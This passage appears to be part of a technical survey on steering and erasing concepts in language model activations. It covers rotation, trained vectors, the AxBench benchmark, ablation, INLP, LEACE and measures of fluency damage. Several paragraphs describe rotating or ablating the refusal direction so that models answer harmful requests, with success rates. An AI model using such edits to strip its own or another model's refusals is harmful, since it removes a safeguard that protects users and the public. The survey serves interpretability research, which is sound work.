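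The best-known example of clamping is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model whose size Anthropic hasn't disclosed. The demonstration didn't compare clamping with simpler methods. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses a variant that raises the feature's activity by a multiple of the highest activity found on the prompt. The autoencoder's output then replaces the original activation, so the edit also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

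Rotation changes an activation's direction and keeps its length. Vu and Nguyen choose a plane that contains the concept direction $u$ and turn the part of the activation in that plane to a chosen angle $\theta$ from $u$. If $P$ projects onto the plane, and $b$ is the direction in the plane at right angles to $u$, the edit is

$$h' = h - Ph + \lVert Ph\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; b).$$

At an angle of 0°, a vector points fully towards the concept, and at 180° it points fully away. In the earlier example, $(3, 4)$ was 36.9° from $u$, and adding the concept moved it to $(3, 5)$, at 31.0°. Rotating $(3, 4)$ to 31.0° instead gives $(2.57, 4.29)$, which has the same direction as $(3, 5)$ but keeps the original length of 5.

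Adding a vector to an activation and rotating the activation to the same final direction have the same effect on the next step of the computation. In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, each attention and feed-forward part begins by rescaling its input to a standard length, so only the direction matters. Vu and Nguyen therefore describe addition as a special case of rotation. However, addition also leaves a longer vector in the residual stream, so whatever later layers add to it has relatively less effect.

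Vu and Nguyen tested rotation on refusal in six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered each model away from refusing 104 harmful requests, and the HarmBench classifier labelled between 62.5% and 87.5% of the answers harmful, depending on the model. Carefully tuned addition produced exactly the same rate as rotation in every model. Rotation's advantage is that it has only one angle to tune, between 0° and 360°, whereas their version of addition needed a separate strength for each layer, with no upper limit.

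For this comparison, they rotated within the plane of $h$ and $u$, which differs for each activation. They recommend instead a fixed plane, defined by $u$ and the first principal component of the directions found at different layers. They compared the two planes by perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output is according to the unedited model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the perplexity at the worst angle was 2.7 in the fixed plane and 33.5 in the plane that varies. In Gemma 2 9B, the values were 2.3 and 35.1, respectively.

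They also ran six shortened benchmarks of 100 questions each, covering general knowledge, arithmetic and common sense. With the fixed plane, accuracy stayed close to the unedited model's at most angles. The clear exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, which did worse on every benchmark between 160° and 280°. These results are decent evidence for the fixed plane, but they don't show that rotation does less damage than tuned addition, because the tests compare one rotation with another.

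### Editing only some activations

Vu and Nguyen used a gate in most of these tests. It lets the rotation act only on activations with a positive component along $u$:

$$h' = \begin{cases} \text{the rotated activation} & \text{if } u^\top h > 0,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The gate suits refusal because activations from harmful and harmless requests lie on opposite sides of zero along the refusal direction, so it leaves most activations from harmless requests unchanged.

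Gating helped the small models most. Without it, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, and sometimes responded to English requests with refusals in another language. The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent without a gate. With the gate, perplexity was lower and varied less across angles.

A gate works equally well with addition, and other researchers had already combined the two. The gate doesn't have to use the steering direction. A separate probe would probably work better, because deciding whether to edit means reading the activations, and the best directions for reading and steering usually differ.

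*Representation Engineering* includes a related edit that acts on every activation but depends on its sign:

$$h' = h + \operatorname{sign}(u^\top h)\,u.$$

This strengthens whichever side of the concept the activation is already on, so a positive text becomes more positive and a negative one more negative.

### Training the vector

Averages, probes and autoencoders all find a direction without checking what it does to the model's output. A trained vector starts from the output instead. The researcher freezes the model's weights, adds a vector $w$ at one layer and adjusts $w$ by gradient descent to make example responses $y$ with the concept more probable:

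$$\min_w\; -\sum_i \log p\,(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i};\; h + \alpha w),$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response. This takes far more computation than averaging, and the result may be harder to interpret, because $w$ can raise the probability of those responses in any way that works. It may not match the way the model itself represents the concept.

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, a trained vector of this kind, with their benchmark AxBench. ReFT stands for representation fine-tuning, and "r1" means the edit uses a single direction. They first tested it on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where it scored more than twice as high as the difference in means.

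### AxBench

AxBench has two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to include a concept in its output. The steering task uses the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, each at two layers, with 500 concepts per layer. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees".

For each concept, the model answers ten everyday instructions that it didn't get in training. Five of them serve to choose the strength, and the score comes from the other five. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades for the concept ($s_c$), instruction following ($s_i$) and fluency ($s_f$),

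$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f},$$

which is zero if any grade is zero. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions apple trees scores 0, and so does an answer that only repeats "apple". Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
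| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoReFT is a larger trained edit that acts at four layers and depends on the activation. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, scored 0.602 and 0.580 on the two 9B sets. Prompting was clearly best in the 9B model and level with LoReFT in the 2B model. The single trained vector came next among the activation edits, and the methods that need no gradient descent on the model's output scored much lower. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering remains "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning.

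All three vector methods did better at the earlier of the two layers in each model. The layers have different lists of concepts, though, so the layer may not be the only reason.

Autoencoder features rank surprisingly low, given that AxBench takes its concepts from the descriptions of these same features. Every concept has a feature that is supposed to represent it, but a wrong description lowers only the autoencoder's score. If a feature labelled "apple trees" responds to orchards in general, adding it produces text about orchards, while a prompt or a trained vector still targets apple trees.

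### Better features

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used many features unsuitable for steering. They distinguish input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which make the model write something. Few features in Gemma 2 do both. Input features typically appear in the first half of the layers, and output features in the last third.

In experiments by Arad and colleagues, an output feature for hair, at a suitable strength, made the model continue "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. At too high a strength, the model repeated "hair". An input feature that detects the word "primary" had no useful effect at any strength. At a high enough strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

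A test for output features takes one run of the model per feature and needs no labelled texts. It first multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature should make more likely. It then amplifies the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measures how probable the most favoured of these tokens becomes.

After Arad and colleagues removed features that scored below 0.1 on this test, the average steering score in Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold gain they report is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published. The filtered features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and reached 87% of its score at layer 20, but scored about half as high as a prompt.

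Even this comparison favours the autoencoder. The filter removes concepts with poor features rather than finding better features for them, so the autoencoder's new averages cover only the remaining concepts, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. The result shows that some features steer well and that a quick test can identify them, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has no good feature.

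Other selection rules may work even better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. This rule outperformed Arad and colleagues' test in all three models the paper covered. Their test scored only 0.233 to 0.292 in those models, so its benefit depends on the setup.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Autoencoders often split one concept across several features, and the paper finds that features close to a probe's direction steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, so adding these neighbours could improve the selection.

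### Better-trained vectors

Better training has narrowed the gap to prompting further than feature selection has. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train a vector on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept ($y_c$) and one without it ($y$). Their method, RePS, increases

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log p\,(y_c \mid x;\, h') - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p\,(y \mid x;\, h'),$$

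where $h'$ is the activation with the vector added and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. The weight $\beta$ is larger when the unedited model considers $y_c$ unlikely. A second term trains the reverse case. When the edit removes the component along the vector, the response without the concept should become the more probable one.

An earlier method, BiPO, also trained on pairs but measured its progress relative to the unedited model. It scored only 0.17 to 0.22 on AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that measuring progress this way keeps the steered model too close to the original. The original model is extremely unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so a method that aims for such answers has to change the model a lot.

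They tested RePS vectors on the AxBench concepts and on 100 of those concepts in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B:

| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector as share of prompt | 108% | 83% | 83% | 58% | 83% | 82% |

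The scores for the two larger models aren't comparable with the rest, because their answers could be up to 768 tokens long instead of 128. The vector's score as a share of the prompt's score is more informative. That share was about 83% in four of the six cases, and the vector did better than the prompt only at layer 10 of the smallest model.

Only part of the improvement comes from the new objective. Wu, Yu and colleagues also trained vectors on the older objective from the previous section but varied the strength at random during training. These vectors scored 0.788 at layer 20 of the 9B model, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1 and 0.892 for RePS. In the 12B and 27B models, the two objectives scored almost the same (1.219 and 1.230 in the 12B model). Much of the gain may therefore come from varying the strength and searching thoroughly for good training settings.

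A later benchmark by another group gives similar results. The specially trained vectors that Xu and colleagues compared with prompts were RePS vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, they again reached 83% of the plain prompt's score. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged about 2.2 out of 4, compared with 2.9 for the prompt.

For broad personality goals in Gemma, such as sounding independent, the difference-in-means vector scored higher than the prompt on expressing the concept (3.16 against 2.57) and slightly higher on the combined score (3.10 against 2.99).

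RePS also does poorly on goals that require exact wording, where the difference in means almost always failed. On goals such as including the word "hooray", it scored 1.64 in Gemma, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, while the prompt scored 2.7 to 3.0. This is probably because a vector pushes every token in the same direction, whether or not the word has already appeared. A push strong enough to produce "hooray" once therefore tends to keep producing it, whereas a model that follows a prompt can use the word just once.

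## Removing a concept

Papers use "removing" a concept to mean three different things. Subtracting the concept's vector suppresses a behaviour. Ablation deletes the part of each activation that lies along the concept direction. Erasure edits the activations until no linear classifier can detect whether the concept is present. An edit that achieves one of these may not achieve the others.

Subtracting a fixed vector from every activation shifts those with the concept and those without it by the same amount, so a new probe trained on the edited activations can separate the two groups as well as before. If the concept is cheerfulness, the model may still write less cheerfully, because its later layers have fixed weights and can't adjust to the edit as a new probe can.

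Shrinking a component has the same limitation. If an edit cuts a component to a tenth of its size, a new probe can make the matching weight ten times larger. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves this for a class of soft filters and tests it. Averaged over three models and seven concepts, new probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both with and without the filter.

### Deleting one component

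For a concept direction $u$ of length 1, we can write the ablation formula as multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u = (I - uu^\top)\,h.$$

We can also build ablation into the model's weights. If $M$ is a matrix that writes into the residual stream, replacing it with $(I - uu^\top)M$ stops it from writing along $u$. For example, when $u = (0, 1)$, this sets the second row of $M$ to zero. If we do this to every matrix and bias that writes into the stream, the component along $u$ is zero at every layer and every token. This has the same result as ablating everywhere, but it needs no extra computation when the model runs and lasts until someone restores the old weights.

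The best-known behaviour that a single direction largely governs is refusal.

Ablation sets the component along $u$ to 0, which isn't always a neutral value. Suppose the component averages 12 on texts about men and 8 on texts about women. Zero is further from both averages than they are from each other, and the later layers may never have received such a value in training.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran into this problem when they tried to remove race and gender from hiring decisions. In early tests, setting the components to zero worked in Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. They therefore moved the component to the midpoint $b$ between the averages of the two groups:

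$$h' = h - (h\cdot u - b)\,u.$$

In the example, $b$ is 10. They applied this edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every token.

The edit reduced bias even when prompting didn't. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, which was enough when the task was simple. But after Karvonen and Marks added a real company's description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B recommended interviews for Black candidates 11 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same CV. With the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5, across all four models and all settings tested. Karvonen and Marks had computed the directions from short synthetic texts, but the edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was the candidate's college.

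The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Karvonen and Marks suspect that the Gemma 3 models are more sensitive because their activation vectors are exceptionally long.

### One projection after another

Erasure is a stricter goal than ablation because even a classifier trained after the edit must fail to detect the concept. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first widely used method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on what is left until no new classifier beats guessing the most common label.

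Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP by removing gender from GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Before the removal, a linear classifier could tell male-biased words from female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, accuracy fell to 49.3%.

INLP needs many rounds because it removes probe directions, and a probe direction usually differs from the difference in means. In the earlier example with text length and sentiment, the class averages differed by $(0, 1)$ and the best probe was $(-1, 2)$. Projecting out the probe direction leaves a difference of

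$$(0, 1) - \tfrac{2}{5}(-1, 2) = (0.4,\, 0.2),$$

so a new classifier can still find sentiment. A second round would remove the only dimension left, and the information about length with it. Projecting out $(0, 1)$ instead makes the two averages equal in one step.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes this second approach, called mean projection. On the same gender task, one mean projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of other words less.

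The extra damage from INLP matters when researchers use erasure to find out what a model relies on. In amnesic probing, they remove a property such as part of speech and check whether the model gets worse at predicting words. A drop is informative only if it is larger than the drop from removing the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran this check on BERT, an older model that fills in words in a sentence. Its accuracy before any edit was 94.1%, and each random figure below uses as many directions as the method to its left:

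| Property removed | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Removing grammatical relations with INLP almost stopped BERT from working, but removing 779 random directions did even more harm, so we can't tell from this result whether BERT uses grammar. Mean projection and LEACE (a more recent method) removed only 41 directions and did more harm than removing random ones every time. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the edited model the correct labels, its accuracy returned to about 97% with mean projection and LEACE, but only to 87% for grammatical relations with INLP.

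### LEACE

In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when linear erasure succeeds and found the smallest edit that achieves it. They consider a concept erased when no linear predictor $s = w^\top h + b$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in $s$, including the one used in logistic regression. They prove that this holds if and only if the average activation is the same for every class.

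The proof that equal averages are enough takes one step. Because the loss $L$ is convex, its average over a class is at least as large as its value at the class's average score (Jensen's inequality). If both classes have the same average activation $\mu$, they also have the same average score, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L(s, z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[L(w^\top\mu + b,\; z)],$$

where $z$ is the label. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives the same answer for every text. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight in the direction of the difference lowers the logistic loss.

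Equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between activation and label. If a share $p$ of the texts has the concept, with $z = 1$ for those texts and $z = 0$ for the rest, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h, z) = p(1-p)\,\Delta\mu,$$

which is zero only when $\Delta\mu$ is zero. An eraser therefore doesn't have to chase one classifier after another. It only has to remove this covariance, and then every linear predictor fails.

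The guarantee covers loss, not accuracy, and the difference occasionally matters. Suppose every text without the concept has an activation of 0, while 90% of texts with it have −1 and the other 10% have +9. Both averages are 0, so a logistic probe learns nothing, but a cutoff at −0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. The guarantee also applies to the distribution used to fit the eraser, so it holds only approximately for new texts.

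Many edits make the averages equal, including mean projection. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in average squared distance. With $\Sigma$ for the total covariance of the activations, $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$ and $c = \operatorname{Cov}(h, z)$, its closed form is

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu),$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions spanned by $Wc$ and $W^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of $W$. Multiplying by $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that is correlated with the label, and $W^{+}$ returns this part to the original scale. LEACE then subtracts it.

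For a concept with two classes, the formula simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top(h - \mu)}{w^\top\Delta\mu}\;\Delta\mu, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

LEACE moves the activation along the difference in means and uses the covariance-adjusted probe $w$ to calculate how far. This probe points in the same direction as the Fisher discriminant, which is the best direction for reading the concept. The steering experiments also favoured using the best reading direction to measure a concept and the difference in means to change it.

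The sentiment example shows how this differs from plain projection. With equally many positive and negative reviews, its total covariance and label covariance are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe is $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = (-1, 2)$, and $w^\top\Delta\mu = 2$. If a review's activation is $(2, 3)$ after subtracting the mean, the probe's output is $-2 + 6 = 4$. LEACE therefore subtracts $4/2 = 2$ times $\Delta\mu = (0, 1)$ from the activation, which gives $(2, 1)$. Plain projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which gives $(2, 0)$.

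After LEACE, the second number is 1 because that is the value predicted from the review's length alone. In this data, the best guess for the second number is half the first. A linear classifier can't use the part that LEACE keeps to detect sentiment, because length and sentiment are uncorrelated here. Over the whole dataset, the average squared change is 0.5 with LEACE and 1 with plain projection.

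LEACE can also make an activation longer, which plain projection never does. In the example, it moves $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. Belrose and colleagues found that editing every layer made the activations in some models grow until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with a plain projection whenever LEACE alone would increase the total variance. The blend still makes the class averages equal.

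The first test of LEACE used BERT's representations of short biographies. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between its success rates for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the profession classifier was retrained on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Making gender linearly unreadable across the whole dataset doesn't guarantee that it is unreadable within each profession, such as among nurses, as Ravfogel and colleagues had already pointed out.

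*MidSteer* (2026) derives the best affine edit for steering a model from one concept to another, such as from horses to dogs. When there is no replacement concept, this edit is the same as LEACE.

### Scrubbing every layer

If a concept is erased at only one layer, other layers can reintroduce it. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased it at the input to every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. Each edit changes the activations at later layers, so they fit the erasers in order. They fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through that layer, and fit the next eraser on the result. They repeat this through the last layer.

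INLP removes too many dimensions for this procedure. In a single layer of BERT, 20 rounds of INLP for 18 part-of-speech labels removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and classifiers could still predict the labels better than chance. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions for the same labels. According to Belrose and colleagues, applying INLP to several layers of a transformer makes the model output gibberish.

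They scrubbed part of speech from seven models, with about 4 million tokens for fitting and another 4 million for testing. The loss is in bits per byte of text, so lower is better:

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
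| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Word frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

SAL is an older method that removes the same directions by plain projection. The last row shows the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency, ignoring the context.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linear information about part of speech. They are probably right, since erasing the same number of random dimensions did almost nothing. But the size of the part-of-speech effect is hard to interpret. In three of the four Pythia models, the scrubbed model predicted text worse than word frequencies alone would, which suggests that the edit damaged something besides grammar. The random control also isn't quite fair, because it matches the number of dimensions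 removed but not how much of the activation they contain, and a few random directions out of thousands usually contain very little.

In LLaMA 7B, erasing part of speech raised the loss by 2.55 bits with SAL and by 1.04 with LEACE, although both methods make part of speech linearly unreadable. Someone who had used only SAL would have thought that the model depended on part of speech more than twice as much as the LEACE result suggests. SAL ignores correlations between dimensions and lacks the term that keeps the average activation in place, so we can't tell from the table which omission raised the loss more.

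The damage from LEACE grew steadily with model size in LLaMA, from 1.04 bits in the 7B model to 1.34 in the 30B model, but not in Pythia, where it was lowest in the 1.4B model and highest in the 6.9B model. Part of speech is also a very broad concept, since every word has one. Belrose and colleagues wanted to see concept scrubbing tested on much narrower concepts, with checks on how the model then behaves.

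### Recent uses of erasure

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used concept scrubbing to test whether a model applies rules of syntax to new kinds of sentence. They trained a small transformer from scratch on translation and on converting sentences to logical formulas. Phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects in the training sentences, but described indirect objects in the test sentences.

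The full model got 47% of these translations and 55% of these formulas right, but part of its network got over 90% of both right when isolated. Removing phrase boundaries reduced the isolated part's accuracy to almost zero on both tasks, while removing grammatical relations did so only on the formulas. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the network uses syntax but also has another way to solve the task. The model had only three encoder and three decoder layers, so the result may not apply to large language models.

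Erasure has had its clearest practical success in document search, which doesn't require generating text from the edited activations. Search engines often compare documents by their embeddings, which are single vectors for whole texts. These vectors also reflect a text's language and source, so a German court summary may end up closer to unrelated German texts than to its own French translation. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove language or source from the embeddings of ten models. In one multilingual task, the matching document became the top result in 83% of searches, up from 18%. Performance on unrelated benchmarks didn't fall.

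Fan and colleagues caution that any erasure of an unwanted property also changes the content if the two are correlated. For example, if most of the French documents in a collection are about farming, an eraser for French will also remove some information about farming.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests whether models have a removable signal for the correctness of an answer. In five models from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B, a classifier detected correct answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.94. RLACE, which finds a projection by training it against a classifier, reduced the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51. After 32 rounds of INLP, it was still 0.58 to 0.75.

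*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a better random control, which removes as much of the activation as LEACE does. It erases negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT, one layer at a time, and measures how much closer this brings pairs of sentences that differ in the concept. For negation, the distance shrank by 3% at layer 3 and by 10% at layer 11, while random erasure changed it by less than 1%. So the erased direction was the relevant one, but most of the difference between the sentences remained, partly because their wording differs.

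### Nonlinear traces

A nonlinear classifier can still detect a concept when activations with and without it have the same average. Suppose activations with the concept are either −2 or +2, equally often, and those without it are 0. Both averages are 0, so the activations don't help a linear probe predict the concept, but their absolute value is always 2 with the concept and 0 without it. A transformer's feed-forward layers can compute absolute values, so the model itself could still use the concept.

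Such traces are common in practice. In the original INLP experiment, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy from word vectors on which linear classifiers had failed. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) repeated the test on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, erasing sycophancy, gender and safety from activations halfway through each model and then training a small neural network to detect them. On average, this network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label by about 18 percentage points after LEACE and about 14 after INLP. Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, so these averages must understate how detectable gender and safety remained.

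To reduce this leak, Avitan and colleagues train a nonlinear probe and move each activation in the direction that most reduces the probe's ability to detect the concept. They allow only directions in which nearby natural activations also vary, limit the size of each step, and retrain the probe every eight steps. They combined this method with LEACE and a correction for differences in covariance, and allowed at most a 3-point loss of accuracy on a related concept they wanted to keep. The leak fell to about 0.1 points in the 37 of 39 cases that stayed within the 3-point limit. Without the restriction on directions, the leak was about 10 points, and fewer cases stayed within the limit.

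When a probe fails to recover an erased concept, this is strong evidence that probes of the same kind can't recover it, but other kinds may. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its erased representations with three kinds of classifier. They predicted gender in biographies with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. In a dataset of dialects, one classifier was about 3 points above the baseline and another about 7, so testing with only the weaker one would have underestimated how much information remained. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes the erasure stronger by keeping fewer dimensions, but this also leaves less room for other information.

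No erasure method can rule out every classifier that might still detect a concept. Belrose and colleagues point out that an activation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form, which nobody could find without the key. They suspect that erasing a concept against all nonlinear classifiers is infeasible without damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They defend linear erasure because networks seem to represent most features linearly, so a linear eraser may remove most of what the model uses. Models performed much worse after concept scrubbing removed part-of-speech information, which supports this argument. The evidence for gender is weaker because Avitan and colleagues tested what a probe could recover after the edit, not what the models wrote.

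### Later layers can rebuild the concept

A language model can also compensate for an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another layer often makes up for part of the lost effect. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could otherwise explain the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same behavior after ablating single attention heads in several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

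Part of this repair happens because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before it predicts a token. If an ablation makes the stream shorter, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains.

These experiments removed parts of the network, not concepts, so they are only indirect evidence about erasure. But later layers can also restore an erased concept. If the edit covers only some tokens, attention can copy the concept from the unedited tokens. A feed-forward layer can also turn a nonlinear trace of the concept into a linear one, or recompute the concept from related information, such as gender from a first name.

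Concept scrubbing removes the concept again before each layer. Karvonen and Marks likewise edited every layer and every token. Building an ablation into the weights blocks only one direction, so the model can still write the same concept along another. Even with scrubbing, each layer could use a nonlinear trace of the concept in its own computation before the next eraser is applied.

### What absence means

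It isn't always clear what removing a concept should produce. Removing a headache from a patient's report leaves a report that doesn't mention one, but a biography without gender is hard to imagine, because almost every real one is about a man, a woman or someone who describes their gender in another way. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) therefore calls erasure ill-defined for concepts that switch between two values, and tests LEACE only on symptoms.

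LEACE did poorly even there. The test was whether it could explain a model's diagnoses. Toker and colleagues changed one symptom at a time in written patient reports and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. They then checked whether each explanation method ranked these changes in the right order. LEACE got 46% of the comparisons right, which is no better than one would expect from guessing. The best method, which looks up similar reports that differ in the symptom, got 75%. (The second figure averages over two more models than the first.)

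One likely reason is that LEACE moves the average of both classes to the overall average, not to "no headache". If half of the reports mention a headache, the edited activation is halfway between "no headache" and "headache", and if a tenth do, it is a tenth of the way. The same text's activation can therefore end up in a different place depending on how common the symptom was in the data used to fit the eraser.

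Under the mathematical definition, a concept is erased when no linear predictor can recover its label from the activations. This is as clear for gender as for headaches, because it doesn't depend on what it would mean for the concept to be absent. But an edit that meets this definition doesn't necessarily show what the model would have written about a person without a gender.

Karvonen and Marks aim for neutrality, which they can test without deciding what a genderless activation is. They set the gender component to the midpoint between its values for men and women, then check whether the model treats male and female candidates who are otherwise identical alike. They don't claim to have removed the concept from the model, which may still associate nurses with women.

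## Loss of fluency, knowledge and instruction following

Every later layer computes with the edited activation, so an edit meant for one concept can also affect grammar, factual recall and how well the model sticks to the question. The usual signs of damage are repeated words, wrong answers and off-topic replies. Researchers measure this damage in several ways, which don't always give consistent results.

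### Measuring the damage

The most common measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 10 equally likely tokens. Papers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some run the edited model on ordinary human text and measure how much worse its predictions get. Others generate text with the edited model and use an unedited model to score it.

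The second use fails when the text repeats itself, because repetition is easy to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated text that only repeated "carrots are carrot" and had a perplexity of 4.3, while a short grammatical question about the sound of the carrot had a perplexity of 50.3. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero.

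*CircuitSteer* (2026) therefore accepts an edit only if the normalised perplexity is between 0.01 and 1.5, since values near zero indicate repetitive text and values above 1.5 indicate incoherent text. The lower limit is very loose, though. The carrot text would pass easily, because its perplexity was about 30% of that of an ordinary sentence about London in the same set of examples.

The divergence that Sadeghi and Becker used as their side-effect limit compares next-token predictions directly. If $p$ and $q$ are the predictions of the unedited and edited model at one position in a neutral text, it is

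$$D = \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

averaged over positions. This picks up changes that are too small to alter what the model writes. But it also counts harmless changes, such as a new preference for "big" over "large".

Benchmarks such as MMLU test whether an edited model has retained its knowledge. Researchers often take the model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, so a model can score well and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

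Repetition is easy to measure. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has 6 distinct words out of 10, so its ratio is 0.6. In Macocco and colleagues' data, this ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency, the highest of all their measures that need little compute. It works because most of the damage in their experiments was repetition, but it would miss a string of random words, which would also get a high ratio.

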